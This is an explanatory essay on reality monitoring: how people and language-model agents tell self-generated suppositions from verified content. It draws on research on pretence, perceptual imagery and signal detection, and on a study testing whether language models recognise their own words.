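# Telling imagination from belief in AI systems that rewrite their own internal state

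## The question and its terms

Reality monitoring is the ability to judge whether content came from the outside world or from one's own mind. Psychologists coined the term for people, who usually know whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it, but sometimes get it wrong. Source monitoring is the wider ability to judge where content came from, including which outside source, such as a newspaper or a friend. Some computer systems now face a version of the same task. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can draw up plans, entertain suppositions and write stories. It holds what it makes up alongside what it has read in a file or confirmed with a tool. It is an open question whether anything can keep the two apart inside such a system, and still do so after the system has rewritten its notes, its working memory or its parameters.

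Imagined content is anything a system has generated (a supposition, plan, story or guess) and has not checked against something outside itself. Verified content has passed a check against an observation, a record or a proof. A monitor is any process that reads a system's internal state or output and classifies the content by its status. It may be part of the system or a separate program.

### A supposition in the notes

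An agent is a language model that can run commands and keep files as well as write text. Consider one whose job is to move a company's database to a new server. Early on, it supposes that last night's backup failed and works out what the move would then require: leaving the old server running, making a fresh copy, and delaying the switch until the copy is complete. It writes some of this in its notes. Then it reads the backup log, which shows that the backup succeeded, and carries on as normal. The next day it opens its notes and finds the line "backup failed".

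Nothing marks those two words as a supposition, and a line copied from a log would look the same. Whether the agent now makes a mistake depends on what it can still work out about the line. People often treat three separate questions here as one.

One question concerns origin, or whether the content came from outside the system or from inside it. "Backup failed" came from inside, and "backup succeeded" came from the log. Another concerns attitude, or what the system does with the content. On the first day the agent only supposed that the backup had failed. If on the second day it treats the same note as true and starts copying the database again, it now relies on it. A third concerns checking, or whether the system has compared the content with anything outside itself. Here it has, and the log showed that the supposition was false, but that result is somewhere in the previous day's work and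 not beside the note.

Origin is harder to classify when a system reads its own notes. On the second day, the agent reads the line as text from a file, as it did the log. A monitor that checked only whether the line arrived as input would class it as external. But the agent wrote the line, and rereading it adds no evidence about the backup.

Five ordinary kinds of content give different patterns of answers. (A hallucination, in the jargon of the field, is a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact.)

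| Kind of content | Origin | Attitude of the system | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction: a story about a failed backup | Inside | Supposes it | No, and nobody needs to |
| Plan: "switch servers at midnight" | Inside, partly from observed facts | Supposes it will happen, and relies on it in deciding what to do next | Not yet; only the event can settle it |
| Hallucination: a log entry the agent made up | Inside | Relies on it | No |
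| Remembered observation: "the log showed a success" | Outside | Relies on it | Yes, when the agent read the log |
| Lucky guess: "the new disk is big enough", which happens to be true | Inside | Relies on it | No |

Fiction and hallucination both come from inside the agent and are both unchecked, but they differ in attitude. A monitor that detects only self-generated content will therefore flag every short story. A hallucination and a lucky guess have the same answers to all three questions, about origin, checking and attitude. They differ only in whether they are true, which depends on the servers and not on the agent. Even a monitor that answered all three questions perfectly could not tell them apart. It could flag both as unchecked, which is probably as much as anyone should ask of it.

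### Pretence without confusion

The most fully developed account of how a mind can suppose something without believing it concerns young children. In *Pretense and Representation*, Leslie (1987) asked how a two-year-old can treat a banana as a telephone without coming to think that some bananas are telephones. Suppose that a child has an inner symbol for cups, and that pretending a shell is a cup links the symbol to the shell. If that link has the same standing as the links to real cups, the symbol now covers shells too, and it becomes less useful to her as she pretends more. Eventually she cannot even pretend that the shell is a cup, because she believes it is one. Leslie called this corruption of the child's symbols representational abuse.

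His solution was decoupling. The mind copies an ordinary representation, such as "this cup is empty", and puts the copy inside something like quotation marks, which suspend its normal ties to truth, reference and existence. The child can then change the copy to "this cup contains tea" while the original keeps functioning as usual. She can reason about the tea using her general knowledge of liquids, but any conclusion she draws from a quoted premise must also stay in quotation marks. If she upturns the cup, for example, she infers that the table is wet, and that conclusion is quoted too.

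Leslie distinguished pretence from error. A man who leaps up because he mistakenly thinks he sees a spider on the table acts as if there were one, but he isn't pretending. His ordinary representation of the table is wrong. An agent that invents a log entry and acts on it is much more like this man than like the child with the banana.

Thirteen years later, Nichols and Stich's *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* proposed a separate store for supposed worlds, the Possible World Box, alongside a Belief Box and a Desire Box. A box is a group of mental states that play the same causal role, and it need not correspond to a place in the brain. Pretence begins when a premise ("this is a telephone") enters the Possible World Box. The pretender's beliefs go in too, but a mechanism called the UpDater removes or alters those that clash with the premise, much as it revises beliefs in response to new information.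 Ordinary inference then fills in the rest. On this account, people who pretend that there is a burglar in the basement do not end up believing it, because the thought never enters the Belief Box.

Imagining does produce one kind of belief. Nichols and Stich explain why pretenders act at all by proposing that a pretender forms conditional beliefs, of the form "if p were the case, then q would be", and wants to behave roughly as the conditional describes. The first day's exercise should have left the migration agent with the belief "if the backup had failed, we would need a fresh copy before switching", but the note omits the "if".

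Nichols and Stich also gathered some informal evidence by having ten college students act out scenes such as a meal in a restaurant. The students said afterwards that they had never mistaken the pretence for reality. One student, pretending to hear a burglar, reached for the phone to call the police but made sure the call did not go through, so her pretence guided her actions while her beliefs limited them.

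A rival view, which Nichols and Stich attribute with some hesitation to the philosophers Robert Gordon and John Barker, is that the pretender simply adds the premise to her existing beliefs. Nichols and Stich object that she would then still believe the premise, and everything she inferred from it, after the game was over. The view looks hopeless as a theory of how children pretend, but it roughly describes an agent with a single notes file.

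The two quarantine theories make largely the same predictions about leakage. Stich and Tarzia (2015) hold in *The pretense debate* that the theories agree completely, apart from terminology, on how the mind keeps pretence separate from belief. On both theories, leakage is a malfunction. For Leslie, an inference strips the quotation marks off a pretend representation, and for Nichols and Stich, a representation lands in the wrong box. The theories disagree about whether a child needs the concept of pretending to pretend with others. Leslie thinks she does. Nichols and Stich think she can pretend without any beliefs about pretending, just as an animal can want food without the concept of a desire.

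That dispute matters for monitoring because, if Nichols and Stich are right, a system could keep its suppositions separate from its beliefs and still be unable to report which was which, since reporting requires a further mechanism. *Distinguishing imagining from perceiving* (2024) draws a similar distinction for mental imagery, between being aware of an image and being aware that one is imagining. A system's success at keeping supposition and belief separate is therefore weak evidence that it can accurately report which is which.

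People don't separate imagination from belief perfectly either. Liao and Gendler (2011), in *Pretense and imagination*, describe an experiment in which readers who met false statements in a story, such as that most forms of mental illness are contagious, became more inclined to believe them. Some philosophers doubt that there is a sharp border between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, last revised January 2026) describes Susanna Schellenberg's argument that an actor deeply immersed in a role is in a state somewhere between imagining and believing. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that borderline cases are a poor reason for treating the two attitudes as one. Their reply seems fair, but a monitor would still need a way to handle the borderline cases.

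### What belief means for a language model

Saying that an agent relies on a note is close to saying that it believes the note, and many people object to using that word of a machine. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of belief, and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents risks treating them as human. On representationalist theories, a belief is embodied in an internal representation, while on dispositionalist theories it is a matter of behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of accounts would grant beliefs to language agents, and calls English their language of thought. The exceptions are psychofunctionalists, who may deny that these systems have beliefs because their internal workings differ so much from ours. If English text can serve as an agent's beliefs, then writing a mere supposition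 into the notes comes close to putting it in the agent's Belief Box.

A more practical objection is that the supposed beliefs are unstable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it. If a user tells a model that the backup failed, it may be hard to know whether the model believes this or is only playing a role.

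The functional reply is to ask what the word "belief" is useful for. According to the Stanford entry, philosophers separate imagining from believing either by a norm (belief aims at truth and imagination does not) or by function (belief guides action directly and imagination typically does not). It is hard to know how to test whether a language model aims at truth, but experiments can reveal function. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes the functional approach, asking whether a single underlying state makes a model's various outputs predictable, and finds that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction. It also concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything, though this matters little if the aim is only to predict the model's outputs.

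In this functional sense, a system believes whatever content it relies on in reasoning and action, defends when challenged, and represents internally in the way it represents what it knows. Using the word this way does not imply that the system is conscious. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measure belief using a similar definition. They present a false claim as the model's own statement, challenge the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and record whether it stands by the claim. They also ask questions whose answers depend on the claim. Finally, they examine the model's internal state with a truth probe, a small classifier trained to pick out statements that the model represents as true. They acknowledge that such probes may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

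The same tests would apply to the migration agent, namely whether it orders a second backup and whether it sticks to "backup failed" when the operator questions it. The objection about shifting context still applies under this definition. An attitude that flips whenever somebody rewords the prompt is little help in predicting what the model will do, so by the functional standard it would not count as a belief. Whether a given model believes a given claim then has to be investigated case by case, and the answer may well be a matter of degree.

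### What changes, and how fast

A language model's weights are its learned parameters, often billions of numbers, which change during training but not during ordinary use. Its activations are the values it computes while it runs. Its context is the text and other input currently available to it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights that someone can reload and run again. The workspace is the temporary internal state that current reasoning draws on. In a language model, this is mainly the activations computed from the context.

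Nichols and Stich also call their Possible World Box a workspace, but it holds only suppositions. In a language model, the supposition, the log entry and the operator's instructions all pass through the same layers of computation. Chat software usually labels which passages came from the user, from a tool and from the model, so the context carries some record of origin, but there is no standard label for "merely supposed". Training may still have produced a functional separation, but we cannot tell from the design whether it has.

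The agent's line about the backup can turn up at each of these levels, and they change at very different rates.

Within a run, the state changes with every word the model produces. The supposition, the plan and the log entry may follow one another within minutes, and while the full text remains, the word "suppose" appears a few lines above everything derived from it. When the text grows too long, the surrounding software may cut or summarise the older parts, and the word "suppose" may be lost.

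Stored notes change over hours or days, and only what the agent wrote down survives into later runs. In the example, the two words survived, but the "suppose" and the log entry were lost.

The weights change only when somebody trains the model further. If a developer trained a later version on the agent's old notes, "backup failed" could leave a trace in the weights, with no line of text to find and correct. Such training can take little material. Sturgeon and colleagues used 300 question-and-answer pairs per figure to retrain models to speak as historical figures. They also set up personas by prompting, which left the weights unchanged.

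Every language model in service rewrites its state within a run, because the text it produces is added to its context. Agents that keep a notes file or a memory between sessions also rewrite what they store. Developers ordinarily change the weights by training a new version, which then stays fixed in service until another replaces it. Under that arrangement, the migration agent would not absorb its mistake into its weights overnight. The arrangement is customary but not technically necessary, and a system that updated its weights as it worked would undergo all three kinds of change at once.

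### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

A monitor often gives a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, and that confidence can be good in two different ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a system's right judgements from its wrong ones.

Suppose the migration agent answers ten questions about the state of the servers, gets seven right, and attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer. Its calibration is perfect because its confidence matches its accuracy, but it has no sensitivity because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. We can measure sensitivity by pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs, and finding the fraction in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting a tie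 as half. Here every pair is a tie, so the score is 0.5, the same as one would expect from tossing a coin.

Suppose the same ten answers had different confidences, with 99% for each of the seven right ones and 90% for each of the three wrong ones. The right answer would have the higher confidence in all 21 pairs, so the sensitivity score would be 1, the highest possible. Calibration would still be very poor. Answers held at 90% should be right nine times in ten, but all three were wrong. Average confidence would be 96.3%, compared with 70% of answers correct.

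An operator who only wants to know how many errors to expect is better off with the flat 70%. But an operator with time to recheck three answers would want the overconfident agent, because every answer it rates below 95% is wrong and every answer it rates above 95% is right. Ten identical numbers can't be adjusted to produce a ranking, but this kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct, since one can learn from past results how often the agent's "90%" answers are right and adjust the figure.

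Neither measure depends on how the agent arrived at its answers. If one of the seven right answers was a lucky guess that the agent held with 99% confidence, it counts in the agent's favour on both.

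## How people tell imagined things from perceived ones

The migration agent's note "backup failed" had nothing attached to show where it came from. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Jon Simons credits the psychologist Marcia Johnson with the insight that people's experiences also carry no tags marking them as real or imagined. Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the concept of reality monitoring in 1981 to explain how people sort memories of real events from memories of imagined ones, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Source Monitoring*. People work out where a memory came from by comparing its features with what they expect real and imagined experiences to be like.

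### Working out where a memory came from

Sensory detail and a specific place and time suggest that a remembered event was perceived. A memory of locking the door, for example, may include the stiffness of the key, the sound of the bolt, and the walk to the bus stop that followed. Traces of mental effort, which psychologists call cognitive operations, suggest that the event was imagined, since someone who deliberately built up an image may remember doing so. *Monitoring what is real* (2017) lists perceptual content and cognitive operations among the features that people are thought to assess.

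In a paper also called *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out a wider framework that covers eyewitness testimony, beliefs picked up from fiction, and cryptomnesia, in which people mistake a remembered idea for a new one of their own. Most judgements about a memory's source are quick and fairly automatic, but others involve reasoning. For example, a person may decide that a remembered conversation was imaginary because she has never met the other speaker. People reason more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

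If people infer the origin of a memory from evidence, misleading evidence should cause errors, and it does. Henkel and Franklin report three studies in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, in which people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it resembled, or was related in meaning to, something they had seen. Errors became more common as the number of similar seen objects grew. This would not happen if each memory carried a reliable label of its origin. In laboratory tests of this kind, people typically perceive some items and produce others themselves, then say which were which. Researchers have since given language models a version of this test with word pairs.

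### Why seeing and imagining overlap

People can also confuse imagination with perception while they are still imagining. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, trace the problem to what imagination is for. Someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door needs to use what their brain has learned about how objects move and look. A complete second perceptual system used only for imagining would prevent confusion but be very wasteful. Copying only the relevant representations would take fewer resources, but without the learned connections the copy couldn't be used to work out what happens next. Reusing the perceptual system itself is therefore efficient, and brain imaging and single-cell recordings indicate that people do this. The quoted copies in Leslie's account of pretence can't be wholly separate either, since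 the child applies her ordinary knowledge to them.

In a classic 1910 experiment, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain spot on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto that spot. None of them noticed the pictures, and they took what they saw for their own imagery. Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?* reports that Perky concluded that mental images must closely resemble ordinary perception.

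Later attempts to reproduce the Perky effect had mixed results. Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023) reports that some of them tested each person repeatedly, which made the results harder to interpret because people tend to change their answers once they work out what an experiment is about. Anyone who knows that a real picture might appear will also start looking for it.

### One critical trial each

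Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by showing each person an unexpected real pattern only once. In their first experiment, 272 people online looked at flickering visual noise, imagined slanted stripes in it, and rated how vivid their imagery was. On the last trial, real stripes slowly appeared in the noise until they were just about detectable. The real stripes had the same slant as the imagined ones for some people and were at right angles to them for others. Participants rated their imagery again and then said whether they thought the pattern had been real or only imagined.

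The experiment compared three models. Let X be the signal from the eyes, V the signal from imagination, P how visible something seems, and I how vivid the person's imagery seems. The constant α sets how much weight X gets.

- Source separation: P = X and I = V. The two signals never mix, so it should make no difference whether the imagined and real stripes match.
- Perky effect: P = αX − V and I = V. The brain attributes incoming signals that match the imagery to imagination and discounts them. Matching imagery should make people less likely to judge the pattern real.
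- Source mixing: P = I = V + αX. The signals add up to a single experience. Matching imagery should make people more likely to judge the pattern real, and those who do should also report more vivid imagery.

The results were consistent with source mixing. When the slants matched, 41% of people judged the pattern real, compared with 25% when the slants differed. The real pattern was so faint that most people in both groups thought they had imagined it. In the matching group, average vividness was 3.12 among those who judged the pattern real and 2.16 among those who judged it imagined.

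Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment because people in the first might have rated the vividness of the real pattern instead of their imagery. The second experiment had 339 people and no real pattern. Those who wrongly thought there had been one still reported more vivid imagery on that trial, 2.8 against 2.29.

Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's opposite result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that her participants demanded more evidence before calling something real. In 1910 few people would have expected a hidden projector, so imagination was the obvious explanation for a faint picture on a wall. A third possibility is that her participants experienced the pictures as real but reasoned that they must be imaginary. This fits rather well with their remark that they would have thought the picture real if they hadn't known they were imagining it.

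### The threshold model

In the source-mixing model, people judge something real when the combined signal is strong enough:

signal = perception + imagery + noise

judged real if signal > threshold

The noise is random variation from moment to moment. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the noise follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, the threshold is 1.5, a faint stimulus adds 1.0, and imagining the same thing adds 0.7.

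| Situation (invented numbers) | Average signal | Noise needed to pass 1.5 | Judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stimulus, no imagery | 0 | more than 1.5 | 7% |
| Imagery alone | 0.7 | more than 0.8 | 21% |
| Stimulus alone | 1.0 | more than 0.5 | 31% |
| Stimulus and imagery | 1.7 | more than −0.2 | 58% |

Imagery helps people detect a real stimulus, but it also triples the rate of false reports when nothing is there. On this account, such mistakes are rare in ordinary life because imagery is usually much weaker than perception and seldom reaches the threshold.

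Signal detection theory, the standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements like these, summarises them with two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of trials with a stimulus on which a person reports one, and the false alarm rate FA is the share of trials without a stimulus on which the person reports one anyway. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(31%) is about −0.5. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person tells presence from absence:

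d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the person is to report a stimulus at all:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

In the invented example, d′ = −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.0 and c = 1.0 without imagery. With imagery, d′ = 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1.0 again, but c falls by 0.7, the strength of the imagery, to 0.3. Imagery has made the person more likely to report a stimulus but no better at telling whether one is present.

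Real participants show the same pattern. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, had people look for faint stripes while imagining the same stripes, different ones or nothing. Imagining the same stripes lowered the average criterion from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second. Sensitivity did not improve in the second experiment (1.72 without imagery, 1.75 with it). These figures alone can't show whether imagery adds to the signal or people lower their threshold while imagining, because either would lower the measured criterion. But Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, found that the shift was specific to the imagined stimulus and did not depend on what people expected to see, which makes a general lowering of the threshold less likely.

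One result fits the simple threshold model less well. If everyone had the same threshold, people with vivid imagery should wrongly judge imagined things real more often, and in the experiment with no real pattern they did. But in the matching group of the first experiment, the people who wrongly judged the real pattern imaginary had also reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials, though the difference was only just significant. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to find a threshold that separates imagined things from real ones. If they are right, the threshold varies between people, and the model does not explain how people set it.

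### The fusiform gyrus and the anterior insula

Dijkstra and several co-authors looked for this mechanism in the brain in a 2025 study in *Neuron*. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes the task. People lay in a scanner and looked at a static-like background, which contained faint diagonal stripes on half the trials. They imagined stripes sloping left or right and said whether the screen really showed any. They were more likely to report stripes when they imagined the same ones they were looking for, even if the screen showed none.

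Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples that is active in both seeing and imagining, predicted whether people would judge a pattern real, even when they had only imagined it. The study calls this activity a reality signal and suggests that it is the sum of perception and imagery. The anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain, appears to turn the signal into a yes-or-no judgment by comparing it with a threshold. On this view, a person could confuse imagination with reality if the fusiform signal were too strong during imagery or the insula's threshold were too low. Dijkstra thinks that a low threshold may contribute to hallucinations in schizophrenia.

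Brain scans of this kind show a correlation. To show that the fusiform signal causes the judgement, researchers would have to stimulate the region and see whether things seemed more or less real. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to do this but said it is technically very difficult. She also expects context to matter, since someone who vividly imagines a pink elephant is unlikely to think it is real.

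### Is strength enough?

The philosopher David Hume held that people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary, but Thomas Reid thought it was nonsense to treat sensation, memory, belief and imagination as differing only in vividness. *Imagery* (2026) partly supports Reid's view, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often summon or move an image at will, which they can't do with a real object.

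A modern version of the vividness view draws on Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*. Fleming proposes that the brain has one set of states for what it might be perceiving, such as stripes that slope left or right, and above them a single, simpler state that runs from "absent" to "present". To decide whether someone is aware of anything, the brain estimates this higher state from the sensory evidence:

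P(A | X) ∝ P(A) × Σ P(W | A) P(X | W)

Here A is presence or absence, W is a possible content, X is the sensory evidence, and the sum is over all possible contents. A strong signal for either slope therefore counts as evidence that something is there. Fleming's theory is about what people report being aware of. Dijkstra and Fleming later extended the idea to imagination in their experiments, where a strong enough mental image would be mistaken for something present.

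The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau argues for a more specialised mechanism, in which circuits in the prefrontal cortex classify activity in sensory areas as reflecting the outside world or not. This classification makes an experience seem real, so two experiences could have the same content and strength even if only one of them seemed real. Both accounts attribute the judgement to a higher-level process, and *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025), a commentary on the Neuron study, describes higher brain regions monitoring the fusiform signals. The accounts differ on what happens when an image is as strong as a perception. If strength is the only cue, the person can't tell them apart, and Dijkstra and Fleming accept this consequence. A dedicated mechanism might still distinguish them if it had other evidence, such as a signal that the person had produced the image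 deliberately.

That extra evidence has problems too. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea point out that images sometimes come to mind without deliberate control, and that people exert similar control over perception whenever they pay attention. They conclude that richness of detail and control each provide only graded evidence, which some flexible process has to weigh. They also cite findings that neurons in the prefrontal cortex have partly shared and partly distinct codes for perceived and remembered things. A monitor could in principle use the distinct part as well as strength, though nobody has shown that the brain does this.

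Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, offers a third view, based on generative adversarial networks from machine learning. In these networks, a generator produces imitations of real data, a discriminator learns to tell the imitations from the real data, and training improves both. Gershman suggests that the visual system acts as a generator and that people experience as real whatever a discriminator in the brain accepts. This would explain why someone looking at a wallpapered wall seems to see the pattern clearly even at the edge of vision, where the eye takes in little detail, but has no such experience of the wallpaper behind her. On this view, the simulated pattern at the edge of vision is good enough for the discriminator to accept it as real.

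A discriminator can learn to use any cue that helps, including the perceptual detail and traces of mental effort that Johnson and Raye identified, so on this account strength is only one cue among many. The theory also predicts that if the generator imitated the world perfectly, no cue would be left and even the best possible discriminator would do no better than chance. Gershman calls the psychological part of the argument "rampantly speculative", and the brain may not train itself in this way.

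In the striped-pattern experiments, people relied on strength to tell imagined stripes from perceived ones, but faint stripes in noise have almost no context and little detail, so strength was nearly the only cue available. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can use strength, but weak evidence that they use nothing else when they wonder whether they really locked the door.

### Confidence, and knowing that one is dreaming

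Even if people sometimes mistake imagery for perception, they might feel less sure when imagery is influencing them. In the threshold example, someone who understood the effect of imagery would be less confident when reporting a stimulus and more confident when saying there was none. Suppose that a stimulus appears on half the trials. Imagery then lowers the share of "real" judgements that are correct from 82% (31 hits for every 7 false alarms) to 73%, and raises the share of correct judgements that nothing was there from 57% to 65%.

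Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming tested this by asking for a confidence rating after every answer. Their final analyses covered 102 people in the first experiment and 111 in the second. In the second experiment, people were slightly more confident in their reports of a stimulus when they were imagining the same one, which is the reverse of what insight would produce. The first experiment showed no significant change. Because these simple comparisons were inconclusive, they relied mainly on a model that estimates how strong a signal has to be before a person reports high confidence. If people had insight, this confidence threshold would stay the same while imagery shifted their answers, but it moved with the answers in both experiments. The settings used to simulate full insight imply that the distances to the confidence thresholds for "present" and "absent" answers differ by 0.4. The 95% ranges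 in both experiments exclude a difference that large, but they don't exclude a little insight.

Confidence still predicted whether an answer was right, about equally well with and without imagery, but it gave no sign that imagery had contributed to the signal.

At the end of the second experiment, though, people correctly said that imagining the same stripes had made them more likely to report seeing some. Their average answer was 68 on a scale from 0 (much less likely) to 100 (much more likely). There was no detectable link between how large a person thought the effect was and how large it had been for that person. People seem to have known in general that imagery could mislead them without being able to tell when it was doing so.

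The two kinds of judgement separate more sharply in lucid dreams, where the dreamer knows that she is dreaming but what she sees still feels real. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming compare lucid dreaming with Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with damaged sight hallucinate but generally know that what they see is not real. In both conditions, a person can correctly judge that an experience is unreal even though it seems no less real. The judgement must therefore draw on something other than how real the experience seems, such as the person's knowledge that they have gone to bed or that their eyesight is failing.

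## Whether language models know which words were their own

Unlike a person's memories, a chat transcript usually has labels showing who wrote each passage, so a language model asked whether it made up a word should only need to check them. Small models still often answer incorrectly.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) gave six openly available models a word-pair test that psychologists use on people. Four were versions of Gemma 3, two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion. The others were Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, a much larger model that uses only part of its network for each word.

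### The word-pair test

In half the trials, the model gets a complete pair, such as "sugar – sweet", and has to copy the second word. In the other half, the second word is a blank, as in "sandpaper – ____", and the model has to fill it with an English word it hasn't used before. It also rates how closely the two words are related, from 0 to 100. Then it labels the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

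Ranjan and colleagues ran three versions:

- Single-turn: the model gives all four answers in one reply.
- Chained: the model answers four questions in succession, with its earlier answers still in view.
- Delayed: the model first works through a block of 10 or 20 pairs. Only then does it see the first word of each pair again and say where the second word came from.

In some of the delayed runs the model also got feedback. Each new message began with a verdict on its previous answer.

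### Judging the source straight away

The first experiment covered the single-turn and chained versions, with 3,456 trials. Every model identified its own words correctly 100% of the time, but the word was still in its context, and a model that answered "internal" to everything would also have scored 100%. Most of the models leaned towards that answer, so the supplied words are the better test. Accuracy on those ranged from perfect to no better than chance. Llama 3.3 70B got 94.4% right in the single-turn version and 100% in the chained one, while the standard Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9% right in the chained version.

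The best predictor of a wrong answer was a failure to copy the supplied word. Gemma 3 12B failed to copy 63.2% of the supplied words in the single-turn version. If a model sees "sugar – sweet", writes "cane" and then calls the word its own, the study counts this as a source error, though the model is arguably right about the word it wrote. For correctly copied words, the predicted accuracy was 90.9% for Gemma 3 12B and between 95.2% and 99.7% for the other models with reliable estimates.

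Copying doesn't explain everything, though. In the chained version, Gemma 3 12B failed to copy only 10.4% of the supplied words, yet it was right about only 69 of the 129 it had copied, compared with all 53 in the single-turn version. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Ranjan and colleagues measured this with the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Gamma fell from 0.77 to −0.28.

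### Judging the source after a delay

The second experiment used the delayed version and produced 72,000 judgements. The models now did better on supplied words than on their own.

| Delayed version | Right on supplied words | Right on own words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Ranjan and colleagues take the advantage for supplied words as support for Johnson and Raye's account of human memory, in which memories of perceived things are more detailed than memories of imagined ones. A simpler explanation is that the models mostly answered "external" when they didn't know. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Most of the models had a sensitivity (d′) of about zero, so they could hardly tell the two sources apart. The exception was Llama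 3.3 70B, with a d′ of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20.

Feedback raised accuracy on the models' own words by 18 points but lowered accuracy on supplied words by 20, so on average the models became less inclined to say "external" without getting better at telling the two apart. People given the same kind of word pairs also tend to attribute their own words to an external source, but they score well above chance.

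Copying failures can't explain the poor results this time. Without feedback, the models were right about only 79.1% of correctly copied words, compared with 67.9% of the rest. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong, averaging only 0.001 points higher on the six-point scale when they were right.

### Two failures under feedback

With feedback and 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 70B got better at telling the sources apart, and its d′ rose to 2.28. But its type 2 AUC, the pair score used for the migration agent's ten answers, was only 0.34, and chance is 0.5. An operator who rechecked the model's least confident answers would therefore find fewer errors than one who picked answers at random.

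Part of the explanation is that Llama's confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, its confidence became a better guide to whether its answers were right under feedback. An invented example shows how a difference between the two kinds can lower the overall score. Suppose a model gives confidence 5 to its five own words and 6 to five supplied ones, and misjudges only one word, a supplied one. The wrong answer then has a confidence of 6, five of the nine right answers have 5, and the other four have 6. That makes the score 2/9, or 0.22, even though the model's confidence reflects only the kind of word. To correct for this, an operator would need to know the true source of each word, which is what the operator is trying to find out.

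Gemma 3 12B had a different problem. With feedback and 10 pairs, its d′ fell to −0.95, which means it was systematically giving the wrong answer. Ranjan and colleagues leave the cause open, but it may simply be where the feedback appears. In the first phase, the label for each pair, such as "Last trial was a perceived trial type", arrives in the same message as the next pair. In the test phase, the right answer to one question appears just before the next question. A model that attached each label to the item beside it would be answering about the wrong item.

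How often this slip would produce a wrong answer depends on the order of the pairs. psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task with Feedback*, a demonstration of the software that ran the study, uses a list of ten pairs in which the source changes at seven of the nine steps, so the slip would give seven wrong answers out of nine. Another demonstration, psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task*, includes a record from the study itself that begins with the same supplied words in the same positions. If the order had been random, the source would have changed at five of the nine steps on average, and the slip would have caused a much weaker reversal. The study's raw records are public, so this should be easy to check.

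### Six small models at temperature 0

Ranjan and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word and so gives practically the same answers to the same prompt. Each model had 200 runs per condition, but these count as 200 separate participants only if the prompts differed, and the results suggest that they didn't differ much. The standard error of Gemma 3 12B's d′ under feedback was 0.02, which implies a standard deviation across runs of about 0.28 (0.02 × √200). If the ten answers in each run had varied independently, the standard deviation would have been roughly 0.7. The very small p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are, and it may be better to treat the study as six case studies.

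The models were also small by current standards, and had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, did much better in a single run of psychscanner's demonstration of the feedback version. It could reason before answering, and given ten pairs, it judged every source correctly with the highest possible confidence. Guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. One run can't show whether size, reasoning or room for a longer transcript made the difference, but it does show that a language model can pass the test.

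### Whether the early pairs were still in view

A model can't look up a pair that is no longer in its context. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with the program Ollama and left the context length, the most text a model can take in at once, at the default. The default depends on the version of Ollama and the hardware, and they report neither. It rose from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in version 0.6.7, according to a change note by tidely in *ollama*. Ollama's *Context length* now lists defaults of about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the graphics card's memory. One of the study's records dates from 1 November 2025, when the default was probably 4,096.

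In code that predates the study, Ollama drops the oldest messages when a chat exceeds the limit, but keeps the system instructions and the latest message. It records the dropped messages only in its debugging log.

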